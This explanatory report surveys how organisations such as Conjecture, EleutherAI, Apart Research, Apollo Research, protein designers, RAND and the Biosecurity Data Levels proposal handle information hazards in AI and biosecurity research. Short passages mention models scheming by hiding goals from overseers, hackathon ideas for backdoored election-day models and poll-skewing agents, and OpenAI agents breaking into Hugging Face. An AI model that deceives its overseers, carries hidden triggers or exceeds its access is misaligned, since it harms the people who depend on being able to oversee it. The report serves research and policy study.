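A hypothetical case shows how the rules work together. A researcher on a public interpretability project, which studies what happens inside a trained network, discovers that one group of the network's internal units does nothing until late in training. This helps explain how the network learns, but it also suggests that a developer could train the same model more cheaply by leaving those units out at first.

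At this point only she knows about the idea. The advice is to treat it as dangerous until she has checked, so she speaks privately to her project leader, who brings in Leahy. Because the idea could conceivably speed up training, they start a separate secret project to test it. The access document lists the three of them. The rest of the interpretability team continues the public project and learns at most that she is also working on something secret.

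If she had already mentioned the result to a friend at another laboratory, she would report the slip to the project leader and Leahy before speaking to the friend again. The three would then decide whether to tell the friend that the idea was sensitive. The policy has no general rule for such mistakes.

She needs an engineer to test the shortcut. She proposes one to the project leader, and everyone on the list gets a chance to object. Leahy settles any disagreement and can veto the choice even if everyone else supports it, though he is supposed to do so only if he knows something they don't. Once approved, the engineer learns everything about the project, though the engineer's manager may learn nothing. If the group turns the work into a joint project with another organisation, that organisation's coordinator also gets access.

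Soon afterwards, a stranger at a conference describes a very similar idea to her. She may listen, but she can't share what she knows in response, even if they will never meet again. If the stranger asks what Conjecture is working on, she can describe its public projects and mention that it has others it does not discuss.

If the shortcut turns out to save nothing, the group and Leahy can agree to make the project private, and the group can then seek outside approval to publish. If the shortcut works, it stays secret. So does the original discovery about the idle units, which other safety researchers could use, because everything related to a secret project is secret unless everyone on the list agrees in writing to exempt it, which the policy calls whitelisting. Whitelisted information becomes private, so colleagues at another safety organisation could hear about the idle units, but she still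 couldn't write a paper about them. For that she would need the agreement of every project member and a strong majority of the outside reviewers, who would presumably have to learn enough about the shortcut to judge whether the paper revealed it.

### Founders, exceptions and breaches

The rules bind managers and founders as well as junior staff. Conjecture wrote that senior executives were "not above this policy", since so much of the policy relied on people trusting them. Leahy must follow the same limits on whitelisted information as everyone else in a secret group. Access doesn't depend on rank, so a junior engineer may know things that a senior one does not.

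However, the rules give the founders much more power than they give staff. Leahy sees every secret and decides alone whether a leak was intentional, though he must explain the decision to everyone who knows the secret. If Leahy is the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour judges the case, and the company "may" bring in outsiders. The policy gives employees no appeal against Leahy's verdict, and it does not specify how Alfour could dismiss Leahy, who is the chief executive.

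An intentional breach leads to immediate dismissal, but an honest mistake does not. Conjecture promised to be particularly lenient in the first few months so that people would report mistakes quickly. It would not fire anyone for raising a concern in good faith unless the leak was especially egregious.

The policy allows few exceptions. Staff may discuss an idea normally if it would help safety research and has only a very small chance of improving capabilities. Urgency is not grounds for an exception, and Conjecture described the process as intentionally slow. Romantic partners get no special treatment, although a researcher can ask the group to add a partner to the list. The policy has no provision for a researcher who believes that a secret project is dangerous and wants to warn a regulator or the public.

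Conjecture asks employees and interns to sign non-disclosure agreements that repeat the policy. This requirement does not mention collaborators at other organisations, whom Conjecture cannot dismiss. Conjecture wrote that trust between organisations rested mostly on the threat that "if you leak agreed-upon secrets your reputation is forever tarnished", and thought this was enough while the field was small.

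Loss of reputation is a weak sanction for leaking a secret. Someone has to trace the leak, which is difficult when secrets pass mainly by word of mouth. The accuser then has to persuade other people without telling them what leaked. And as more people enter the field, fewer of them will know or care who broke a promise to Conjecture.

### Objections to the policy

The most detailed criticism in the LessWrong comments on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* came from someone at Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum. The commenter found the document thoughtful but disliked decisions by consensus in an organisation that had to move fast, and suggested making one person responsible for each decision, perhaps subject to a veto by a set number of others. The commenter also warned that outside reviewers could take months over something that should take days, and said Conjecture should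 get them to promise an answer within, say, a month.

The same commenter worried that if Leahy alone knew every secret, he would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, and said a second person should know everything too. The commenter also worried that Leahy might become a bottleneck, and proposed deadlines for the coordinator: the same day for a question about sharing private information, two days for adding someone to a secret project, and five working days for an opinion on changing a label.

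Another commenter noticed that the more people at Conjecture knew a secret, the harder it would be to reclassify it as private, because all of them had to agree. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, all five members of a small project will agree 59% of the time, but all ten members of a larger one only 35% of the time. Conjecture made a similar calculation about accidental leaks, which become more likely as more people know a secret.

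Nobody from Conjecture replied in the thread. The standalone version on the company's website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), does not adopt the proposals. It keeps the unanimity rule and sets no deadlines. It also drops the names of possible outside reviewers, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, whom Conjecture was still approaching in July.

The following year a former employee made a broader case against secrecy in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023), drawing on personal experience without naming Conjecture. Beren's main complaint was that nobody can test a claim that an idea is too dangerous to share, so the person making it looks brilliant and responsible and never has to find out that the idea doesn't work. Beren had often heard of "super infohazardous" ideas that, once revealed, turned out to have been in the published literature for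 years, with mixed results.

Conjecture had tried to prevent some of this. It wrote that access to a secret was "by no means a sign of social status" and that nobody should lose standing for keeping one. But Beren had seen access become a marker of rank in organisations, partly because senior people see more secrets and decide what counts as one. Leaders could cite reasons they couldn't share, and a manager acting in bad faith could use secrecy to stop staff from comparing notes about misconduct. The essay warns that such rules allow this last abuse but gives no example of it, at Conjecture or elsewhere.

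Beren proposed that people call an idea infohazardous only with strong evidence on four points:

- It advances capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading machine learning conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- The field doesn't already know it.
- It has no particular value for safety.

The hypothetical finding about idle units would fail the last test, so the researcher could publish it. Conjecture's policy would have made it secret because it might make training cheaper. Beren's second condition is the most doubtful. As another safety researcher pointed out on the forum, an early step towards a new kind of AI might do nothing impressive until someone found the missing pieces, so a test based on today's systems would allow its publication. The fourth condition also seems too generous, since a large gain in capabilities could outweigh a small benefit to safety.

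In June 2023, anonymous critics of Conjecture again raised concerns about Leahy's power. They argued that staff who couldn't see most of the company's work would struggle to judge whether the company was adding to the risks it meant to reduce. They also pointed out that the policy was an internal document that Leahy or the company's owners could overturn under commercial pressure. Conjecture called their article a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. Its published reply did not address the policy.

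### The policy since 2022

Four months after posting the policy, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *a retrospective after 8 months of work*, reported that it was binding on all employees. Many people had praised it, but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. This was a poor result, since the policy was meant partly to help organisations share secrets under common rules. Conjecture had also decided to publish faster and with less polish to get more criticism, but it would continue to restrict access to infohazardous work.

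In 2023 Conjecture withheld details of its new research plan, "cognitive emulation", which aimed to build AI systems that reason in human-like ways. Critics attributed the withholding to the policy and complained that they couldn't evaluate the plan. They suggested that the company show the details to a small group of trusted researchers, much as its publication procedure already required.

Conjecture's website still carried the policy in 2026. In it, the company commits to quarterly reviews where staff can discuss what has gone badly, but it does not seem to have published any results. One forum commenter had asked for a progress report after six months, while recognising that an honest one might reveal something secret. The retrospective, published around the six-month mark, covered who had adopted the policy, but not how many projects were secret, how often the outside reviewers had met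 or whether anyone had broken the rules.

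## Open communities, visiting researchers and outside evaluators

Conjecture could dismiss an employee who leaked a secret, but the worst it could do to an outside collaborator was damage that person's reputation. Many people who work on AI safety are outsiders, including volunteers, students at weekend events and testers hired to examine a company's models. An organisation can ask members for a signature and write confidentiality into partners' contracts. Neither binds a reader who finds an idea and uses it, so the organisation also has to decide what readers can see.

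### EleutherAI, where anyone could join

EleutherAI began in July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on Discord, a chat service, for people who wanted to build an open version of OpenAI's GPT-3. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory with no formal membership, where people belonged if they considered themselves members. Everyone could read all the channels except a few for administration and moderation. Members discussed nearly all their research in writing, so a newcomer could search the full history of a project.

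Leahy, whose experience at EleutherAI helped shape Conjecture's policy, thought the community had done remarkably well at not publicising everything it discovered, but that such an open group could contain information only up to a point. On a public channel, an idea reaches readers as soon as someone posts it, before anyone has considered whether it is dangerous. A moderator can delete the message but can't find out who has read it. Phang and colleagues acknowledged that, although they gave serious thought to major releases, they could not examine every conversation in the same way and relied on community norms to keep people responsible.

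Other open groups did more of their work in private. According to Phang and colleagues, BigScience worked through an invitation-only chat group, and LAION did much of its early research on a second, private server.

EleutherAI limited which models it would release. Leahy said it had never had a policy of publishing everything, and that it would not release a model that was unprecedentedly large or better than any existing one. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives the example of a model with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, which the group would not release because nobody could know what it might do. EleutherAI stayed well within this limit, as its GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the largest open language model in the world, had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters.

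EleutherAI's main argument for release was that researchers with little money needed large models to study safety, especially to find out what happens inside them. It also argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed that a simple method worked if a developer spent enough on it. Well-funded organisations could then build their own models, and several did. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause nearly all the harm, and thought secrecy would not stop them.

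EleutherAI offered no calculation for the 99% figure. The argument also fits a government better than a lone criminal, who could never train a large model but can easily download one. And it justifies only copying something that already exists. If a volunteer discovers something new on the server, which was the case that worried Leahy, no earlier paper has already done the damage.

Readers took up ideas from the server. Phang and colleagues wrote that outsiders could publish the group's findings without credit, and that members sometimes had to correct the public record. They accepted this as a drawback of openness. When members shared a program that generated images from text, other people soon produced many variants, and a hazardous idea could have spread in the same way.

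EleutherAI became a nonprofit in 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff, but its server still barely distinguishes between employees, volunteers and outside collaborators. In a recent project, EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether removing information related to biological weapons from a model's training data could make the model safer. The researchers avoided much of the disclosure problem by working with what Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) calls safe stand-ins for dangerous content. They measured the result with about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on background knowledge that, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, was "not unsafe in itself".

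The filtered models lacked the unwanted knowledge, resisted attempts to put it back and performed about as well as before on other tasks. EleutherAI released all 18 models from the study, including one trained on unfiltered data and described in *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered*, so other researchers could check the comparison. Because the study used stand-ins, it provides only indirect evidence about truly dangerous knowledge.

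### Apart Research's weekend events

Apart Research may know its contributors for only a weekend. It runs hackathons where small teams complete a research project in two or three days, and it invites the best teams into a longer programme called Apart Lab. Kamil, in *AIxBio Hackathon*, counted more than 55 events and 7,000 participants by early 2026.

Some of the projects are dual-use by design. Before a May 2024 event on AI and democracy, Kran (2024) suggested in *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society* that teams train agents to skew opinion polls or build a language model with hidden behaviour that would start on election day. The event was open to anyone. Kran recognised that some results might be too risky to share freely, encouraged teams to propose countermeasures, and wrote that Apart applied its Responsible Disclosure Policy to all its events and published research.

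A biosecurity hackathon in April 2026 gives a better idea of how Apart handles such work. Apart organised it with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and biosecurity, and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) set out the safeguards before the event in *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*. The organisers would review submissions for information hazards before making them public, so the process did not depend on teams to recognise and report their own hazards. They would hold back any code or data they judged would make misuse easier. They had also rejected topics that involved directly stress-testing biosafety measures.

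Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues do not say who would carry out the hazard review. More than 40 judges from biosecurity and AI safety organisations would score the projects, but only on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. The plan also has no deadline for the review decision and no way for a team to contest it.

BlueDot Impact's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity* advises participants to find experienced mentors, check their reasoning with others and plan who will have access to a dataset before they create it. The advice refers to the "unilateralist's curse". If 24 people decide that a project is too risky and a 25th goes ahead, the caution of the other 24 does not prevent it. The problem grows with the size of an event. If 100 teams each considered a dangerous project, and each independently had a 1% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead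 would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Central review prevents the least cautious team from having the final say on what Apart publishes. But the review comes after the team has done the work, and its members have their own copies, which they could post elsewhere. Rejecting a topic in advance avoids this, though a team could still pursue it on its own.

### What Apart's longer-term contributors sign

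Apart Research asks more of people who continue into the Lab. Its *Apart Lab Agreement* form asks every member to accept the Lab's guidelines and state in what capacity they are joining. Apart treats a completed form as agreement. According to Apart's *Follow the Lab Agreement*, the agreement covers information hazards, behaviour, authorship, shared funding and what Apart expects of participants. It applies both to the Studio, where teams develop their hackathon projects, and to Apart's fellowships. Because one form covers all this, temporary researchers learn when they join that there are rules on hazardous information, even if they come from a field that has none.

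Lab members must also follow Apart Research's *Code of Conduct*, which requires honesty and forbids harassment and discrimination. Someone who breaks it may lose their place in the Lab, be barred from future events and fellowships, or be reported to the local authorities. Members can report violations anonymously. Apart can revise the code at any time, and a revision binds every member once announced on Discord or by email.

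Exclusion could matter a good deal to someone trying to enter the field, since the Lab offers mentors and a route to publication, but it matters much less to someone who has already left. Apart Research's *Authorship Contribution Guidelines* require papers from Lab projects to list Apart as an affiliation, so it has its own reasons to be careful about what members publish.

### How Apollo Research decides what to publish

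Apollo Research tests other companies' models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, and reports that it ran evaluations for all the major AI laboratories in 2025. It therefore has to protect its clients' secrets as well as any hazardous findings of its own.

In an early post on security, Apollo Research wrote that everyone involved in a collaboration should be under a non-disclosure agreement. It would limit sensitive information to as few people as practical, even among its own staff. A researcher might see only the name "model 1", without learning which company had built it. If a test required access to a model's inner workings, Apollo was willing to work under constant supervision in a room at the client's offices, on computers cut off from outside networks. It could also give the client some of the tests to run, with some form of oversight.

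Apollo classified its projects as secret, private or public, the same three levels Conjecture used. Every new project started as secret, and anyone who wanted to share it more widely had to justify doing so. The director, Marius Hobbhahn, decided after consulting the people who had proposed the project and, optionally, a member of the security team. This was much faster than Conjecture's requirement that everyone on a project agree, but it gave the decision to someone who also had to retain the organisation's clients. Apollo said it might later give trusted outsiders a say.

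Apollo saw good reasons to publish, since laboratories could use its tools to make their models safer and academics could find its mistakes. It planned to limit the risks by widening access in small steps where it could.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) revises these rules and refers to the early post as the organisation's previous policy.

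| Subject | Early security post | Norms of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | Start as secret | Start at the highest level of privacy |
| Levels of sharing | Secret, private and public | Varying degrees of openness, without named levels |
| Decider | The director, after consultation | No named person or body |
| Experiments | Only if the benefits clearly outweigh the harms; outside experts consulted when the stakes are high | The same test of benefits and harms; no specific rule on outside experts |
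| Training models for catastrophically dangerous behaviour | Apollo does not do it | Apollo does not do it and never will |
| Conflicts of interest | No rules | Four rules |

The newer document states more firmly what Apollo will refuse to do, but it is less clear about who decides. A client or employee could not tell from it whether the director still makes the final decision on publication.

Apollo starts every project as secret, but it has still published early evidence that leading models can scheme, meaning pursue a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. In Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the team that works on monitoring AI agents said it intended to be open and publish regularly.

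### Being paid by the company under test

The companies Apollo tests generally pay for the tests, an obvious weakness that its conflict-of-interest rules address. Apollo asks for a fair market price and refuses any payment that depends on the result. It does not accept separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company has to stay out of that company's evaluation.

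These rules deal with gifts, shares and success fees, but an evaluator paid at the market rate may still want the client to come back. Apollo acknowledges the wider danger in its norms on science communication, where it promises to report its findings truthfully and to help prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations. In January 2026, after it had published the rules, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and setting up a team to sell safety products. The published rules don't address cases where a company Apollo evaluates also buys its products.

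### What a client can keep out of a report

Apollo removes sensitive information from its publications, but its norms do not distinguish between details that are dangerous and details that a client merely wants to keep private. The norms do bar Apollo from accepting work that would misrepresent its research or results. It could presumably agree to leave out a client's trade secret, but not to a cut that made the findings misleading.

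METR, another organisation that evaluates AI models, made such a cut in its review of how OpenAI assessed the dangers of its gpt-oss models. METR (2025) reported that a publication review did not change its conclusions. However, OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between a published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI had responded to its request for clearer criteria on risk thresholds. Readers therefore lost some evidence about whether OpenAI had followed outside advice, for a reason unrelated to misuse, and they know about the edit only because METR disclosed it.

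OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the confidentiality and publication terms for the company's outside testers. Canada's AI safety institute has proposed that evaluators practise "selective disclosure". As UK AISI summarises it, evaluators explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous datasets and the details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. This reduces the risk of misuse and keeps test material out of future models' training data, where it would spoil the test. Selective disclosure would not have justified the cut to METR's report.

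In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators need the same access as employees while a model is still in development. It said that incidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had their origins much earlier than any test of a finished model. In November, it described a four-month pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators worked across training, testing and internal use of models. The pilot includes public reports and openness about the limits on the evaluators' work. That openness will matter more as access grows, because evaluators with employee-level access will also learn more that they can't publish.

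## Protein designers' commitments: a charter that individuals sign

In 2024 some protein designers tried a charter that each scientist signs personally. Protein designers work in many separate university laboratories and companies, with no employer or client in common. Apollo Research, by contrast, can write its rules into a contract with the company it tests.

Protein designers use AI to invent new proteins for medicines, vaccines and industry, but someone could use the same software to design a toxin. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety. The charter came out of discussions during and after the summit, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. Scientists presented the charter, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*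 (2024), at a conference in Boston on 8 March 2024. It had more than 90 signers that day, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024).

The signers reason that a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. That usually means ordering synthetic DNA from a company, so they treat the order as the main point for stopping misuse. This lets them keep methods and software open by default, whereas Conjecture restricted sharing by default. They would limit access to an AI system only if they had identified meaningful risks that they could not resolve, and they warn against using risk as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science".

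### The ten commitments

| Kind | What signers promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Work to avoid | To refrain from research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse (1) | Very little, since the signer judges what is likely |
| Emergencies | To support preparation for and response to disease outbreaks (2) | Published work and membership of response teams |
| DNA orders | To buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders (3) and help improve screening (4) | Whether a supplier says it screens, but not what a laboratory orders |
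| Evaluation | To evaluate their own software and reduce its risks (5), improve evaluation methods (6) and review risks at regular, secure meetings (7) | Whether a released tool comes with an evaluation, and whether meetings take place |
| Reporting | To report concerning research practices (8) and communicate the benefits and risks of their own work (9) | Risk statements in papers, but not concerns that a signer kept quiet about |
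| Upkeep | To revise the commitments and share them with newcomers (10) | Whether the text changes |

Only the first commitment rules out any research, and it doesn't define "overall harm" or name anyone to settle disagreements. A virologist who thinks an experiment will help vaccine makers and a colleague who thinks it will help terrorists could both sign in good faith. Signers also agree to carry out the commitments in whatever ways are "appropriate for them", so they have wide discretion over even the more specific promises.

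The rule on buying DNA is the most concrete. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Customers* explains that a buyer can look for a supplier's public statement that it screens orders, or ask for one. Such a statement is still only the supplier's own claim, and a laboratory's purchase records are normally private. As a stronger check, the charter suggests making screening a condition of publication, so that a journal could ask where the DNA came from. The US government had planned to require federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen orders, but President Trump rescinded the executive order behind that plan in January 2025, as Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* notes.

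The promise to evaluate software depends more on the signer. The charter suggests testing a system before release, fixing any problems found, and limiting release if a meaningful risk remains, but it sets no threshold for "meaningful". Outsiders can still see some of the resulting decisions. The developers of ESM3, a model of proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Several of these developers signed the charter, though they may well have made the same choice without it.

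The charter gives little help to signers who want to report a colleague. It mentions "appropriate authorities" without naming any, and it offers no protection to a junior scientist who reports a powerful colleague.

### Who signed and who did not

A week after its launch, the charter had 154 signatories from 28 countries, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024). By 24 April 2025 it had 186. They included the Nobel laureates David Baker and Frances Arnold, the geneticist George Church, staff of Microsoft, Merck and Novo Nordisk, and six scientists working in China. A separate list of supporters includes people from DNA suppliers and biosecurity groups, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta.

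No Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signers, although the company's AlphaFold program had predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the company followed Google's AI principles and had consulted widely before releasing AlphaFold. Two DeepMind researchers had signed by April 2025, but they did not include Demis Hassabis or John Jumper, whose work on AlphaFold earned them a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, alongside Baker.

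GeekWire also reports that a signature does not imply endorsement by the signer's institution, and that the organisers do not intend to enforce the commitments. Four people at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, signed, but Ginkgo itself made no commitment. Unlike a company policy, a personal commitment still applies when a scientist changes jobs. But the charter leaves out most of the people who do the hands-on work. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes the signers as scientists who lead research teams, and invites "all senior researchers" to join. Students and postdoctoral researchers, who write much of the code and place many of the DNA orders, hear about the commitments only if their supervisors tell them.

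A signer who breaks a promise in the protein designers' charter risks at most embarrassment. Funders can do more to enforce commitments because they control money. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) proposes that funding agreements allow for review of publications, and that funders inspect laboratories and suspend or end support after a major violation.

### What the signers did next

The community held a roundtable in August 2024 and a workshop in Copenhagen that November, and it also ran a survey. Rosetta Commons (2025), the network of laboratories that develops the Rosetta protein-design software, drew on all three for a public comment to the US government on safety in chemical and biological AI models. Scientists and policymakers met again in January 2025, and *Biodesign in Focus* (Rosetta Commons, 2025) describes a workshop on overseeing AI held the next day.

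*Responsible Biodesign Workshop* lists the actions that came out of that month's discussions as recommendations for scientists, policymakers and funders. One priority was screening that can handle AI-designed sequences. The meetings partly fulfil the seventh commitment, but the follow-up work is mostly advice on what to do next. There seems to be no public record of how many signers test their software before release, check their DNA suppliers, or have reported anyone.

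### The DNA-screening study and its locked data

The most substantial work in the spirit of the charter began before the charter existed. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, who both later signed it, wanted to know whether the software that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders would recognise toxins redesigned by AI. They brought an early paper to a workshop connected with the October 2023 summit. According to The Tech (2025), Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told them at the workshop that they probably didn't want to distribute the paper.

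They spent most of the next two years fixing the screening software. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists collaborators from DNA suppliers, screening software developers and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. The group designed more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on computers, without making any of them, and found that the screening tools did not catch them consistently. The developers then updated their software, which still missed a small fraction, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Science published the results on 2 October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

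The delay resembles coordinated disclosure, though the wait was much longer than Project Zero's 90 days. The main difference is that the repair was good but incomplete, so publishing every sequence and program would have helped anyone trying to get past it. But other screening companies needed some of this material to test their own tools.

The team chose managed access. IBBIS holds the sensitive data and code, and researchers apply for access by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts judges whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist and whether the project needs the material. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from fairly harmless summaries up to the working software, so an applicant may get only some of it. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

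The plan also lets IBBIS declassify material once secrecy no longer matters, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running. Horvitz has said this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The scheme settles several questions that the charter leaves open, but only for one study's data and code.

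### RAND's procedure for deciding case by case

An organisation that regularly produces such findings needs a way to decide how to handle each one. RAND, an American research institute, has published a procedure for its own biosecurity centre. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) asks project leaders to fill in two forms.

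The project leader completes the first form with the proposal, usually in under half an hour. Its questions cover whether the work is likely to create an information hazard, who could exploit it, how much harm they could do, and what good the information could do. Someone who answers "no" to the first question can skip most of the rest if the centre's leadership agrees. The second form takes about an hour and is due within eight weeks of an approved project starting, or by the project's midpoint if that comes sooner. The team fills in both forms again at the end, before publication, to catch unforeseen hazards.

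Likelihood and consequence each get a score from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the two scores into a recommendation:

- At low risk, the research goes ahead without restriction.
- At intermediate risk, the team publishes the results without the hazardous parts, such as the method or sensitive datasets.
- At high risk, the research goes ahead, but only selected people who need the results receive them.
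- At critical risk, the team does not do the research.

In Atanda and colleagues' example, a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence is rated intermediate risk. They admit that the grid handles rare disasters badly, because it can give a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance the same score. If the disaster would kill a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths at a 0.01% chance and 10,000 at a 1% chance. They advise reviewers to treat the grid as one view of a study's risk and to think harder about unlikely catastrophes.

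The centre's leaders make the final decision after working with the project leader. In difficult cases they can convene a review board that includes outside experts, but the board only advises. The procedure recommends feedback channels for researchers but describes no formal appeal. Like the federal policy on biology, it relies on project leaders to notice and admit that their own work is dangerous. The procedure is still far more definite than the protein designers' charter, under which signers who find a risk in their own software also decide whether it is serious.

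### Biosecurity Data Levels

Some biologists think that even a good review before publication comes too late. The virologist Michael Imperiale told a National Academies workshop that most people who do such reviews don't know what to look for, and that authors turned down by one journal may try others. He is also an author of *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), which proposes classifying dangerous data before anyone collects it.

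A longer version, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), divides biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them. The name is similar to that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, though monitoring is optional |
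| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Managed access, with logs and limits on downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Proof of the user's identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how they spread or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance and the strictest security |

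At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and receive only results that have passed a check. British researchers already study health records this way through the OpenSAFELY platform. For pathogen data, the check could also look for dangerous sequences or instructions, which would make it a form of publication review. The operator would stop scientists from taking away a model trained on the most hazardous data.

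Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Lead scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, local or regional committees would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would handle the most worrying experiments. A researcher who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover only new data. They would apply to all scientists regardless of who funds them, unlike the federal policy of July 2026.

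The evidence for the levels comes largely from ESM3 and Evo 2. Both models did noticeably worse on tasks involving the viruses their developers had left out of the training data. Some of the researchers who proposed the levels then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at making predictions about such viruses, including which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving data out therefore gives little protection if anyone can download it and train the model on it. Jassi Pannu, the senior author of the Science article, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert guidance on which data are risky and have to guess.

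Pannu doesn't expect the controls to stop everyone. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, she argued that governments have little use for a weapon that would also infect their own people. Her main worry is small groups and individuals. Even minor barriers could matter for them, since anyone can now download most of the data anonymously. The interviewer said about 1% of biological data would face restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues add that the levels could also help open science, because a developer could release a model more freely if the data needed to make it dangerous were controlled.

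They acknowledge a gap in the evidence. The upper levels are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, as well as its genetic sequence. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses thrive. If that approach keeps improving, the levels will restrict the wrong data and need revision. Data that is already public also stays public under the levels.

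Support for the scheme is narrower than some coverage suggests. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but according to the abstract in Science, they had endorsed an "entreaty" to prevent harmful uses of AI, which doesn't show that they back the five levels. The entreaty came out of a meeting held 50 years after geneticists gathered at Asilomar, California, to agree on rules for their new techniques. It was one of 27 such appeals, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

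### The cost to open science

COVID-19 is the hardest case for the proposal. Scientists published the virus's first genome on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were choosing designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A University of Virginia academic points out in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) that much of the early research, on how the virus enters cells and evades antibodies, would probably have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

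Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. But somebody has to decide that an outbreak is serious, and in January 2020 nobody knew how far COVID-19 would spread. The exception may also be too narrow, because it doesn't cover related pathogens. Pannu herself said that COVID-19 vaccine designers knew which protein to target because of earlier research on the related virus behind the 2003 SARS epidemic. Under the levels, approved scientists could still use such data, but a laboratory new to the field would have to apply for access during an emergency.

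Delays are likely in ordinary times too. The National Institutes of Health already screens requests for human genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite complaints that its committees can take months and give obscure reasons for their decisions. They propose deadlines and appeals to avoid the same problems. Biohub, a research organisation that offers biological AI models, warns in its *Request for Research Access* form that approval to work with restricted keywords or sequences may take up to 30 days. A long project can tolerate that wait, but it could use up much of the time a student has for a summer project.

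Other critics doubt that the benefits of limiting pathogen data would outweigh the harms. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports warnings that such limits could hold back science and international cooperation, and cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and fighting epidemics. Some experts question whether leaving out pathogen data does much to limit dangerous capabilities, since designers often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

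Career incentives may be a bigger obstacle than any of these arguments. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the tools themselves, with stricter checks on users as the risk rises. The Virginia academic, who sits on promotion committees, objects in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that universities reward published papers, open code and freely downloadable models. It took years to persuade these committees to count open software at all, and most would give little credit for a tool that people had to apply to use. The laboratory would also have to pay to keep the service running. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared secure platform so that small laboratories can comply. That would help with running costs but wouldn't change what promotion committees reward.

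## Google DeepMind's publication review and its contracts

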